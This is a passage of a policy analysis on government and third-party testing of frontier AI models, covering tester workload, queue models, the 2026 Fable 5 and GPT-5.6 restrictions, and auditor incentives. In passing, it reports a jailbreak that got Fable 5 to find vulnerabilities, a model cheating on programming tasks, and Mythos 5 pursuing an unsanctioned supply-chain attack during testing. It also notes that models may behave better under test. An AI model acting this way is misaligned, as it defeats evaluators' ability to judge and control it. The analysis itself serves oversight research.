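Once submissions have risen by 21%, the wait is as long as it was before the tool. Longer files have a similar effect, but an office that counted only submissions would not see that they were the cause. If the number of submissions stays the same but each takes 20% longer to review, capacity returns to 10 and the wait to two months.

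Barry Schindler, the acting patents commissioner, said that AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, could shorten the patent process to one year (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). In February 2026 the average application took 27.9 months, including 22.2 months waiting for a first decision, so most of the delay was time in the queue. Agents that helped only after the first decision could not bring the total down to a year. The office would have to complete many more first decisions, either by hiring or by spending fewer hours on each.

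The US patent office raised examiners' output quotas three months after it made AI search mandatory. The tools may not have led to the higher quotas, since the office was also trying to cut its backlog. But the two changes came so close together that their effects on quality will be hard to separate. GAO lists expanded AI search, heavier workloads and reduced training as parts of the same effort.

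The early results are mixed. By August 2026 the backlog had fallen to about 756,000 applications, but the average wait for a final decision was 11% longer than in January 2025. The share of examiners leaving each year had risen from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6%. GAO estimates that unless fewer examiners leave, the office probably won't reach its goal of a backlog under 599,000 before 2031, even with examiners doing more work.

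Schindler expected faster decisions because "you can pick up the phone and have conversations", presumably with applicants. Such calls would be a good use of saved time, because they can settle misunderstandings that would otherwise take another round of letters. But the office now limits how many such interviews it credits examiners for.

The new quota also offsets some of the time AI saves, since it cut about an hour per application for examiners who had worked at the old minimum. The search takes up to 10 hours, so AI would have to make it at least 10% faster to recover that hour, and faster still to give the examiner any extra time for the documents the tool missed.

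## Government review of AI models in 2025 and 2026

The US patent office has nearly 9,000 examiners, who check applications against requirements set by law and have the legal power to refuse a patent. The US government reviews AI models through a testing center that receives about $10 million a year, and developers are free to decline the review. Even so, in the summer of 2026 the government kept two leading models from most of their users for two to three weeks each.

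### The executive order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to design a review of new models. The review starts with a classified benchmark that tests a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", such as breaking into computer networks. The agencies set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is above it.

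A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids or banks, and can work with the government to choose those partners. Developers can also ask for a ruling on a model they are still building. Because the benchmark measures only cyber skills, the review would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

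Breaking Defense (2026) reports that a developer can decline to share its model but can't opt out of the NSA's judgment, and that the agency may not tell the developer what it concluded. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark. The NSA can presumably test a model that is already on sale without the developer's help, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release, when a test would be most useful.

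The order does not require the testers to reach a decision or write a report, and it states that it does not authorize any licensing or preclearance requirement. A developer can therefore release a model after 30 days whether or not the testers have finished. Release is the default outcome, as a grant is at the patent office, but the testers have no equivalent of a patent examiner's power to refuse an application when a defect is found in time. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer who offers ten is still taking part.

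An unsigned draft of the order had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The final order allowed a third of that time, which would matter less if the government tripled the number of testers, at least for work that they can divide. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order came with no new money, and warns that the review may be too short to identify risks.

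The White House said on August 3 that its voluntary AI testing framework was finished, but did not publish it. It also did not say when companies would begin using the framework (Wang, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmark and its thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not (Constantin, 2026). It remained unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026).

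To judge whether testers have enough time, outsiders need to know how long a review lasts, who does it and what the testers do when they find a problem. There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, but that reason doesn't justify hiding these other details.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. The NSA helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to this arrangement and proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, independently assess the evaluations. It acknowledges that this would take more time and resources but argues that the burden would be manageable because these centers already have secure facilities and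 technical staff. But if the assessment had to fit into the same 30 days, it would leave less time for the tests.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the framework left out cheaper models whose weights anyone can download. Like the Swedish breast-screening trial, this would reduce the workload by giving some cases less scrutiny, though a model's price and openness are only rough guides to its risk. Cheap models are usually less capable, but nobody can recall an open model if the government misjudges its risk.

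### Money and staff

A center in the Commerce Department does most of the civilian testing. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the fall of 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

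The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated the center's fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting part of a government loan. In May 2026, it estimated that the center needed $26 million a year to do a basic version of the work the administration had assigned to it and $84 million a year to do all of it. The administration had asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, but it prepared that request before the spring's jump in AI hacking ability. The $84 million would cover writing standards and tracking foreign AI as well as testing new models.

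IFP assumes that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people if the center bought nothing else. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If it did most of them in the nearly two years it had been working with OpenAI and Anthropic, it averaged about two a month. The announcement also covered new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so the number of submissions was about to rise.

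Releases come in clusters, which makes a workload of two evaluations a month harder to manage. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26. The center tested all three. A patent office can let applications wait during a rush, but a center with 30 days per model has to assign fewer testers to each one.

Suppose a hypothetical center has 24 testers, and one tester would need 12 months on average to find a particular dangerous capability. If one model arrives in a month, all 24 can work on it, and under the search model used earlier, they have a 14% chance of missing the capability. If three models arrive together, each gets eight testers, and the chance of a miss rises to 51%. The center's records would show no backlog, because every review would end on time.

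The center has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired them within days. According to CyberScoop, the next director, Chris Fall, left in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while continuing to run NIST. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Bueno Rebolledo, 2026) reported that in October the White House planned to bring in three senior officials from the center, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that politics might influence the center's findings. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more money.

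The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on the safety of certain AI systems had stopped. The claim that the center had stopped publishing is somewhat too broad, because its list of publications on the NIST website includes an assessment of a Chinese model released in August and draft guidance open for comment until February 2027. But if the center does not publish its results on American models, nobody outside the government can compare those results with what happens after release. Researchers could study patent examiners only because they had records of individual decisions.

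Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is much better equipped. It reports £66 million in annual funding, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing power. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This suggests that its testers are competent, but also means that a regulator who refused any model with a major gap would have approved none of them. An approval office would therefore need a standard for how large a gap is acceptable.

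The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets the EU's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models and require developers to restrict or withdraw them, but developers do not need the office's approval before release. China comes closer to approval regulation, because its 2023 rules on generative AI require many services offered to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the government. Those checks deal largely with content, such as political speech, so the reviewers' work is quite different from testing a model for hacking skills.

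### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Neither of the two American cases followed the procedure in the executive order, because the agencies had not finished designing it.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Barred foreign nationals from using it, three days after release | Asked OpenAI to limit the release in advance |
| Form | Export controls | A request |
| Known reason | A report of a way around its safeguards | Hacking ability like that of Anthropic's Mythos |
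| Period of limited or no access | June 12 to July 1 | June 26 to July 9 |
| How it ended | Anthropic added a stricter filter | The government did more tests |

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organizations. In the weeks before the launch, US and UK government testers, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

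The government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and did not explain the security concern in detail. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States too, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

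Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the evidence was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. All eight that it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including its own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

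If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, and the order was a wrongful refusal that deprived users of access for nearly three weeks. In the government's defense, a method that gets past the safeguards on a harmless task might be adapted to a dangerous one, and officials could not know on June 12 how far this one could be adapted. Nearly all of the public detail also comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted. Still, comparing Fable with older models was an obvious check, and doing it before the order would have been far less disruptive than doing it afterwards.

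Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which makes the product slightly worse for users. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong. The government let more than 100 US organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable on June 30.

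Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to offer it only to partners the government had approved, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. During the preview, the government approved access customer by customer, The Next Web (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg.

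Most of the published evidence on GPT-5.6 comes from OpenAI. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's top version found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack on its own. That kept it below OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber risk. OpenAI added that such thresholds can't capture every way someone might use a model or combine it with other tools. This is a fair argument for caution, but it applies to every model, so officials can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

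CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had cleared the company to release the model, and OpenAI released it to the public two days later. A White House official disputed the source's account, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release their models.

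Under the order, the default outcome of an unfinished review is release. OpenAI nevertheless waited until officials were satisfied. Two weeks earlier, it had seen the government shut down a competitor's product within three days of its launch. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. It also describes a letter in which Lutnick said the company had agreed to collaborate on future releases. For the most capable models, the default outcome in the summer of 2026 was probably closer to delay than the order suggests.

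If companies keep waiting like this, a shortage of testers will mostly delay harmless models rather than let dangerous ones through. Two cases are too few to show whether companies will keep waiting, and both came before the framework was complete. Still, it is a little worrying that both restrictions ended within three weeks, under pressure from two of the world's most valuable startups and their customers.

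It is also unclear how much the test results mattered. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decisions on either model, and attributes the order on Fable and Mythos to a struggle among people with influence over the president. If officials decided without consulting the testers, having more testers would not have improved the decision.

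### Strain on the tests

Evaluators were already complaining about short access in April 2025. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with an upcoming model, whereas one GPT-4 tester recalled having six months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the same month that it had tested OpenAI's o3 over a relatively short time with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have brought out higher performance.

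A short or low-budget test tends to understate the dangerous things a model can do. A tester can prove that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability once, but if the tester fails, the model may be incapable or the tester may have given up too early. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that cheaper tests may understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

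Thorough testing is expensive relative to the center's budget. Before the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on A100 chips, an older kind of AI processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that search would cost about $1 million, a tenth of the center's annual funding, and it covered one kind of weakness in one family of models. Developers can make up some of the difference, and Anthropic has promised the government computing power and staff for testing. This helps, but it means that a company supplies some of the resources for its own review.

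IFP notes that evaluators also read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a task, or failed only because the question was faulty. Models that cheat add to this work, because a high score may overstate their ability and someone has to check how they got it. According to the Center for AI Safety, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on programming tasks more often than any other publicly available model it had given the same tests.

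Tests become outdated as models improve. IFP's budget assumes that many tests can run for years before they need major changes, which looks optimistic for hacking tests. A model first beat UK AISI's small, weakly defended practice network in April 2026. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest one in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had already found performance in some areas doubling every eight months. When models improve this quickly, a testing body has to build harder tests while it runs the current ones, so its workload grows even if developers release no more models than before.

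A setup error in the December test gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, which made the task easier. The test also had no active defenders, so it is not evidence that the models could break into a well-guarded company. The institute reported the error and still concluded that the test supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" cyber risks. There is no evidence that haste caused the error. But test networks are complicated enough that careful people get them wrong, and an error that made the task impossible would make a dangerous model look safe. Testers can repeat a suspicious run if they have a few spare days.

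Testing can also be dangerous. In October 2026, UK AISI published an investigation of one of its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on). Testers often work with such models with the safeguards removed, and they have to spend some of their time on containment. Drug reviewers don't have this problem because they work from a written file.

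More time would not help reviewers assess evidence that a company withholds. In November 2026, METR used internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers speed up their research too.

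That concern is reasonable, and METR itself had seen the data. But outside experts, who would be the most likely to notice an error, can't check its reasoning. Drug companies also have trade secrets that the FDA's reviewers can read and the public can't, but a drug's side effects eventually show up in patients. No later event is likely to reveal whether METR's estimate was right.

### Proposals in Congress

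The executive order leaves Congress to decide whether testing should be compulsory. The Congressional Research Service lists two relevant proposals: the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluations of certain models before release, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency and security testing. Two other proposals address more directly who would review models and what reviewers could do with the results.

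The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verifiers, which are private organizations licensed to assess AI developers or their models. Developers would hire the verifiers. This could add capacity faster than government hiring, because verifiers could pay salaries closer to those in the industry and add staff as releases increased. The government would still have to license verifiers and check their work, and the patent office's experience with its own quality checks suggests that checking is easy to neglect. How to pay verifiers so that they don't favor their clients is a separate problem.

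A Senate draft would let the government block the release of a model. That power would be weaker than it seems if developers could release a model whenever the government failed to object in time.

Some developers also want a law of this kind. Anthropic wrote on the day of the Fable order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI objected to government-managed access as a long-term default but said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. Both companies had just seen how much harm an improvised review can do. A law could make reviews more predictable, but it would also require more of them, and the center would need far more than the roughly 28 people its present budget could pay for.

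## Forecast for AI model approval

The evidence from patents, drugs and medicine points to six ways AI model review could fail. For each, the table gives the strength of the evidence, the condition that would probably cause the failure, and a sign outsiders could look for.

| Failure | Strength of the evidence | Trigger in AI review | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin review that drifts to the default outcome | Strong for patents, indirect for drugs | More models per tester, under a law that settles unfinished reviews automatically | Tester hours per model fall while the default outcome becomes more common |
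| Decisions bunched at deadlines | Strong that decisions bunch, moderate that they are worse | A fixed limit, with managers judged on meeting it | Many decisions in the last few days, and later problems concentrated among them |
| Fees that reward approval | Moderate, mostly from one pair of researchers | Fees due on release, or verifiers whom developers hire | Approvals rise when income falls short, or lenient verifiers gain clients |
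| Resubmission until approval | Moderate, for patents only | Cheap, unlimited retries | Many approvals on a third or later attempt, after small changes |
| Quality scores that hide errors | Strong that the US patent office has this problem | Rechecks only of the problems that testers report | High scores while outsiders keep finding serious flaws |
| Over-reliance on AI tools | Strong in medical trials, little evidence from government offices | Shorter hours because a tool does part of the work | Testers rarely find anything the tool missed |

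The safest prediction is that overworked testers will examine each model less thoroughly, because this requires only a shortage of tester hours. How much this affects decisions will depend on how hard dangerous capabilities are to find, and the default outcome will determine whether the testers mostly let dangerous models through or mostly delay safe ones. An office could publish the tester hours spent on each model without revealing any test, and a fall in those hours would be an early warning of less thorough review.

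Bunching is almost as likely. Cohen and colleagues point to similar rushes in patent approvals and court decisions, so bunching is not unique to drug regulators. They suggest that rushed regulators lean toward approval because the number of drugs an agency approves is easy to see, while side effects may take years to appear. Companies and patient groups also campaign for approval. AI developers would do the same, but an AI office might fear a single well-publicized disaster more than their complaints, so some of its last-minute decisions could be refusals.

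Taxpayers currently fund the US testing center, so fees give it no incentive to approve models. Fees could create such an incentive if Congress replaced taxpayer funding with a charge due when a model is released, or if developers hired their own verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act proposes.

Resubmission makes it more likely that a dangerous model will be approved if testers start afresh each time. If each independent review has a 20% chance of missing the problem, a developer who submits the same model five times has a 67% chance of passing at least once. A sensible office would keep its earlier findings, so the more realistic danger is that a developer changes the model just enough to pass the test it failed. For example, the filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 blocks the reported technique but may not block others.

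Quality scores for AI model reviews could easily be misleading. At the patent office, hardly anyone looks again at a decision once a checker has found no error in it. The equivalent in AI review is a report in which the reviewer found nothing dangerous, which the developer also has no reason to dispute.

Over-reliance on AI tools could be worse in AI model approval than in medicine, because the best available tool for reading a model's output may be another model from the same company, and both could miss the same errors.

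### How a small office falls behind

Suppose an office has four test teams and each takes a month on average to review a model, so the office can clear 48 models a year. The other assumptions are the same as in the earlier queue model, except that four teams share one line.

| Models submitted a year | Share of capacity in use | Mean wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 63% | 6 days |
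| 36 | 75% | 15 days |
| 40 | 83% | 30 days |
| 44 | 92% | 75 days |
| 46 | 96% | 166 days |

A 15% rise in submissions, from 40 to 46, makes the wait more than five times as long. Even at 40 submissions, about a third of the models would wait over 30 days for a team, so a 30-day limit would expire before their testing began.

The office could respond by cutting its average review by 12%, from a month to about 27 days, which would bring the wait at 46 models back down to 29 days. Under the earlier search model, if a full month of testing missed 13.5% of dangerous capabilities, the shorter review would miss about 17%.

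Hiring a fifth team would work better, cutting the wait at 46 models a year to 13 days without reducing testing. If a team has six people and each costs $350,000 a year, the figure the Institute for Progress assumed, the fifth team would cost $2.1 million a year, or about $46,000 per model. Most developers of frontier models would pay that to avoid a five-month wait.

Actual waits could be longer than those in the table, because companies tend to release models in clusters. They could also be shorter, because developers know months ahead roughly when a model will be ready and could book a team in advance.

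### Whether updates count as submissions

The number of submissions depends heavily on what the law treats as a new model. Carpenter and Ezell point out that developers and their customers can fine-tune a model (train it further for a particular purpose) or embed it in software that gives it new abilities. Either can change how dangerous the model is. The FDA approves new uses of a drug separately, even though the molecule stays the same.

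In the example, an office that receives 40 new models a year would reach 46 submissions with only six updates. If ten developers each sent an update every month, the office would receive 120 updates a year and its backlog would grow without limit. But if updates never required review, a developer could win approval for a weak model and then train it into a much stronger one.

A workable rule would probably give updates a short, mostly automated review and require a full one only when test scores rise by a set amount. If each short review took a team one week, 24 of them would use about as much capacity as six full reviews. The office should measure the rise from the last version it fully reviewed. If it compared each update only with the one before, a developer could make a large change in ten small steps without a full review.

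An approval office could not review every fine-tuned version of a model, because customers may make thousands. It could instead test how easily fine-tuning can remove the original model's safeguards. Researchers are working on models that resist such changes, but Carpenter and Ezell consider it an open question how far this can solve the problem.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval works because it rests on conditions that took most of a century to develop. Regulators know which harms to look for and which companies are running trials. Trials involve enough patients to estimate how common those harms are, and a company can hardly sell a new drug in secret. A drug that fails usually goes unused and harms nobody, whereas someone could steal an unreleased AI model or misuse it inside the company that built it. An office that reviews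 models only before release would act too late to prevent either.

Carpenter and Ezell consider the two most serious obstacles to be enforcing the rules on testing and release and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. The lack of indicators weakens the forecast about workload. In the search model, more hours always help because the reviewer knows what a defect looks like. They help much less when nobody has thought of the right test. Regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices, and twice as many examiners running the same tests would also have missed that risk. An AI model may also behave better during a test than in ordinary use, and more hours of the same test might not reveal this.

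Workload therefore probably explains a smaller share of mistakes in AI review than in patent review. It still matters because overloaded testers don't have time to invent new tests.

An AI office would also find it hard to learn from its record, because it would review far fewer models than the 1.4 million patent applications Frakes and Wasserman studied. Suppose that a heavier workload doubled wrongful approvals from 5% to 10% of decisions. To detect this reliably, the office would need about 430 decisions from before the change and another 430 from after it. At 40 models a year, making that many decisions would take more than two decades.

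Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The US drug law of 1906 let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but Congress did not require review before sale until the 1930s or proof of effectiveness until 1962. AI regulation could develop in similar stages, starting with reporting rules that help regulators learn what to look for. They acknowledge that, under this plan, a catastrophe could happen before regulators have learned enough.

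AI review also has advantages over patent and drug review. There are very few models to review, so in the example each one gets a six-person team for a month, or roughly 960 hours of work, compared with about 20 hours for a patent application. The largest developers can also pay fees that most inventors could not afford, though they can pay for lobbyists and lawyers too.

Testers can also automate much of their work. Once they have built a test for hacking ability, they can run it on every later model with little staff time, whereas a drug company has to recruit new patients for every trial. People still have to interpret the results and replace tests that have become too easy. Automation should therefore help most with updates to existing models and least with models that have new abilities.

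### The case against pre-approval

Some critics argue that pre-approval would do more harm than it prevents. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a beta blocker, which is a type of heart drug. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. According to estimates the essay cites, delays in approving beta blockers caused thousands of deaths a year. The public blames officials for approving a drug that harms people, but rarely for deaths that earlier approval would have prevented, so officials are too cautious.

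The essay contrasts the 10 to 15 years that a drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last. Castro notes in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. These comparisons exaggerate the likely delay. Most of a drug's 10 to 15 years is spent on research and trials, and the FDA's target for a standard review is 10 months.

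But even a modest delay matters for a product with such a short life. If a model stays current for a year, a 30-day review takes up 8% of that time. In the capacity example, a 166-day wait followed by a month of review would take up more than half of the year.

Nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether review is worth the delay. If, for illustration, a month's delay costs the public $100 million per model, then reviewing 40 models a year for a month each costs $4 billion a year. Review would be worth that if it prevented a $10 billion cyberattack every two years, but not if it prevented one only every five years. Delay probably costs less than it appears to, because people can keep using the previous model. An office can also reduce delay by hiring, as the FDA did after 1992.

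Castro also makes a political argument, which is harder to answer. Once a company needs permission, officials can hold up its products for reasons unrelated to safety. Castro mentions Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which would have gone very differently if the government could have blocked all of the company's leading models. Claims Journal (2026) reported in May that the dispute might complicate any agreement to test Anthropic's models, and that the White House had opposed the company's plan to give more people access to Mythos. In November, an Associated Press story published by PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026) reported that officials at the federal testing center had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

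The government restricted two models in the summer of 2026 without a pre-approval law or a published safety standard. In August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested records that would identify the legal authority behind the review framework (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). A pre-approval law could set a standard, require written reasons and let developers appeal to a court. It could also make political interference easier, because an official who wanted to punish a company could find its test results inadequate. Pre-approval would reduce interference only if courts were willing and able to overturn such decisions quickly.

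Castro adds that American rules would burden American companies while people could still download foreign models. The history of drug regulation is mildly reassuring, because European countries once had looser standards than the United States and, as Carpenter and Ezell note, later moved toward the American approach. But a foreign drug company needs permission to sell to Americans, whereas anyone with an internet connection can download an open model. Holding back an American model may therefore only give people time to fix vulnerable systems before a similar foreign model is released.

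Both critics also argue that pre-approval resembles censorship because AI models produce speech. Better staffing would not resolve that objection, which the courts would have to decide.

Castro would rather give the federal testing center more money and keep its partnerships with developers voluntary. That would avoid giving officials a veto, but it would not solve the workload problem, because overworked testers miss the same capabilities whether or not their office can block a release.

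### Who chooses and pays the auditor

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They therefore avoid deadline pressure, but an audit could last until the model it covers is obsolete.

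Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the companies' agreement with the White House does not define who may audit or what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and could gain from stricter qualifications, but is right that the agreement leaves these terms undefined. A developer could hire a firm that helped design its safeguards, or limit the audit to the areas where it expects to do well.

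The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on their findings and to have no other significant business with the developer. These rules are sensible, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describes an evaluator who worries about not being invited back after a critical report. A flat fee does not remove that worry if the developer chooses which evaluators return.

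The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure their emissions.

The system had several formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Even so, auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, which was less than it cost to take the measurements.

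The experiment covered 473 plants. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance in the first year |
| Rechecks | No routine rechecks | Engineers from independent colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
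| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully for the plants that did not choose or pay them, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. Plants under the new system also polluted less, with the largest reductions among the dirtiest.

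Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of random assignment alone. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could still bribe its assigned auditor if no one rechecked the audits, and the auditor could not afford to take the measurements if the fee was too low. The higher fee in effect covered hours of work that many auditors had been skipping.

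The Gujarat results may not carry over fully to AI. Engineers can measure a chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit, but evaluators may reasonably disagree about whether a model is too dangerous. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while probably only a handful of organizations can test a frontier model well. If reviews were randomly assigned among five evaluators, each would get about a fifth of a developer's reviews and would still have some reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

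The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, fund them through fees from companies that opt in, and act as a neutral intermediary by assigning them to audits. The proposal relies on private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

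The Gujarat experiment is evidence against letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. The proposal's main weakness is that the fees are optional, so a company with something to hide could stay out. Even in Gujarat, where audits were required, about 30% of the plants in the experiment filed no report in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule covered them.

Neutral assignment also doesn't settle who gets accredited. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into reducing risks from AI. If a clearinghouse chose auditors by lottery, companies and politicians would have more reason to fight over who could enter the lottery. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) warns that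 a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. For example, a company could use a narrow but favorable audit to defend itself after an accident.

### Time limits, fees, rechecks and monitoring

Of the other remedies, a minimum review time has the best evidence, because the promotion study by Frakes and Wasserman comes close to isolating the effect of an examiner's hours. The minimum should be set in hours of work rather than days, since an office could meet a 30-day minimum by assigning one tester to a model for a month. A minimum also requires more staff. In the capacity example, with 46 models a year, if the average review took 5% longer, the work would exceed the four teams' capacity and the backlog would grow indefinitely.

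Giving reviewers a right to extend the deadline should reduce rushed decisions, but the evidence is indirect. In Carpenter and Grimmer's model, the regulator rushes because it loses a bonus by deciding late, so an extension would help only if it did not count as a missed deadline. Decisions might then bunch at the end of the extension, much as the cluster of drug approvals shifted when Congress moved the deadline. To limit delay and political pressure, a law could allow one fixed-length extension and require the office to explain it in writing. Cohen and colleagues also suggest requiring regulators to spread approvals more evenly over time. An AI office could do something similar by staggering due dates when several models arrive together.

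Charging for review upfront, whatever the outcome, would remove the direct reward for approval. That may not be enough, because the patent office's bias toward approval was more likely to appear when the office was short of money. An AI office would depend on very few companies for its fees. If six companies paid equal shares and one stopped submitting models, the office would lose a sixth of its fee income. A yearly levy on large developers would be steadier than a fee per model, and the office would not earn more by attracting submissions.

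In a blind re-review, a second team retests a sample of models without knowing what the first team concluded. The Gujarat rechecks are encouraging, though they were introduced alongside other changes. If the office in the capacity example received 40 models a year and retested 20% of them, the eight extra reviews would use up all its spare capacity, so it would need a fifth team. Eight reviews would also be too few to estimate an error rate precisely. It might be better to repeat a few important tests on every model.

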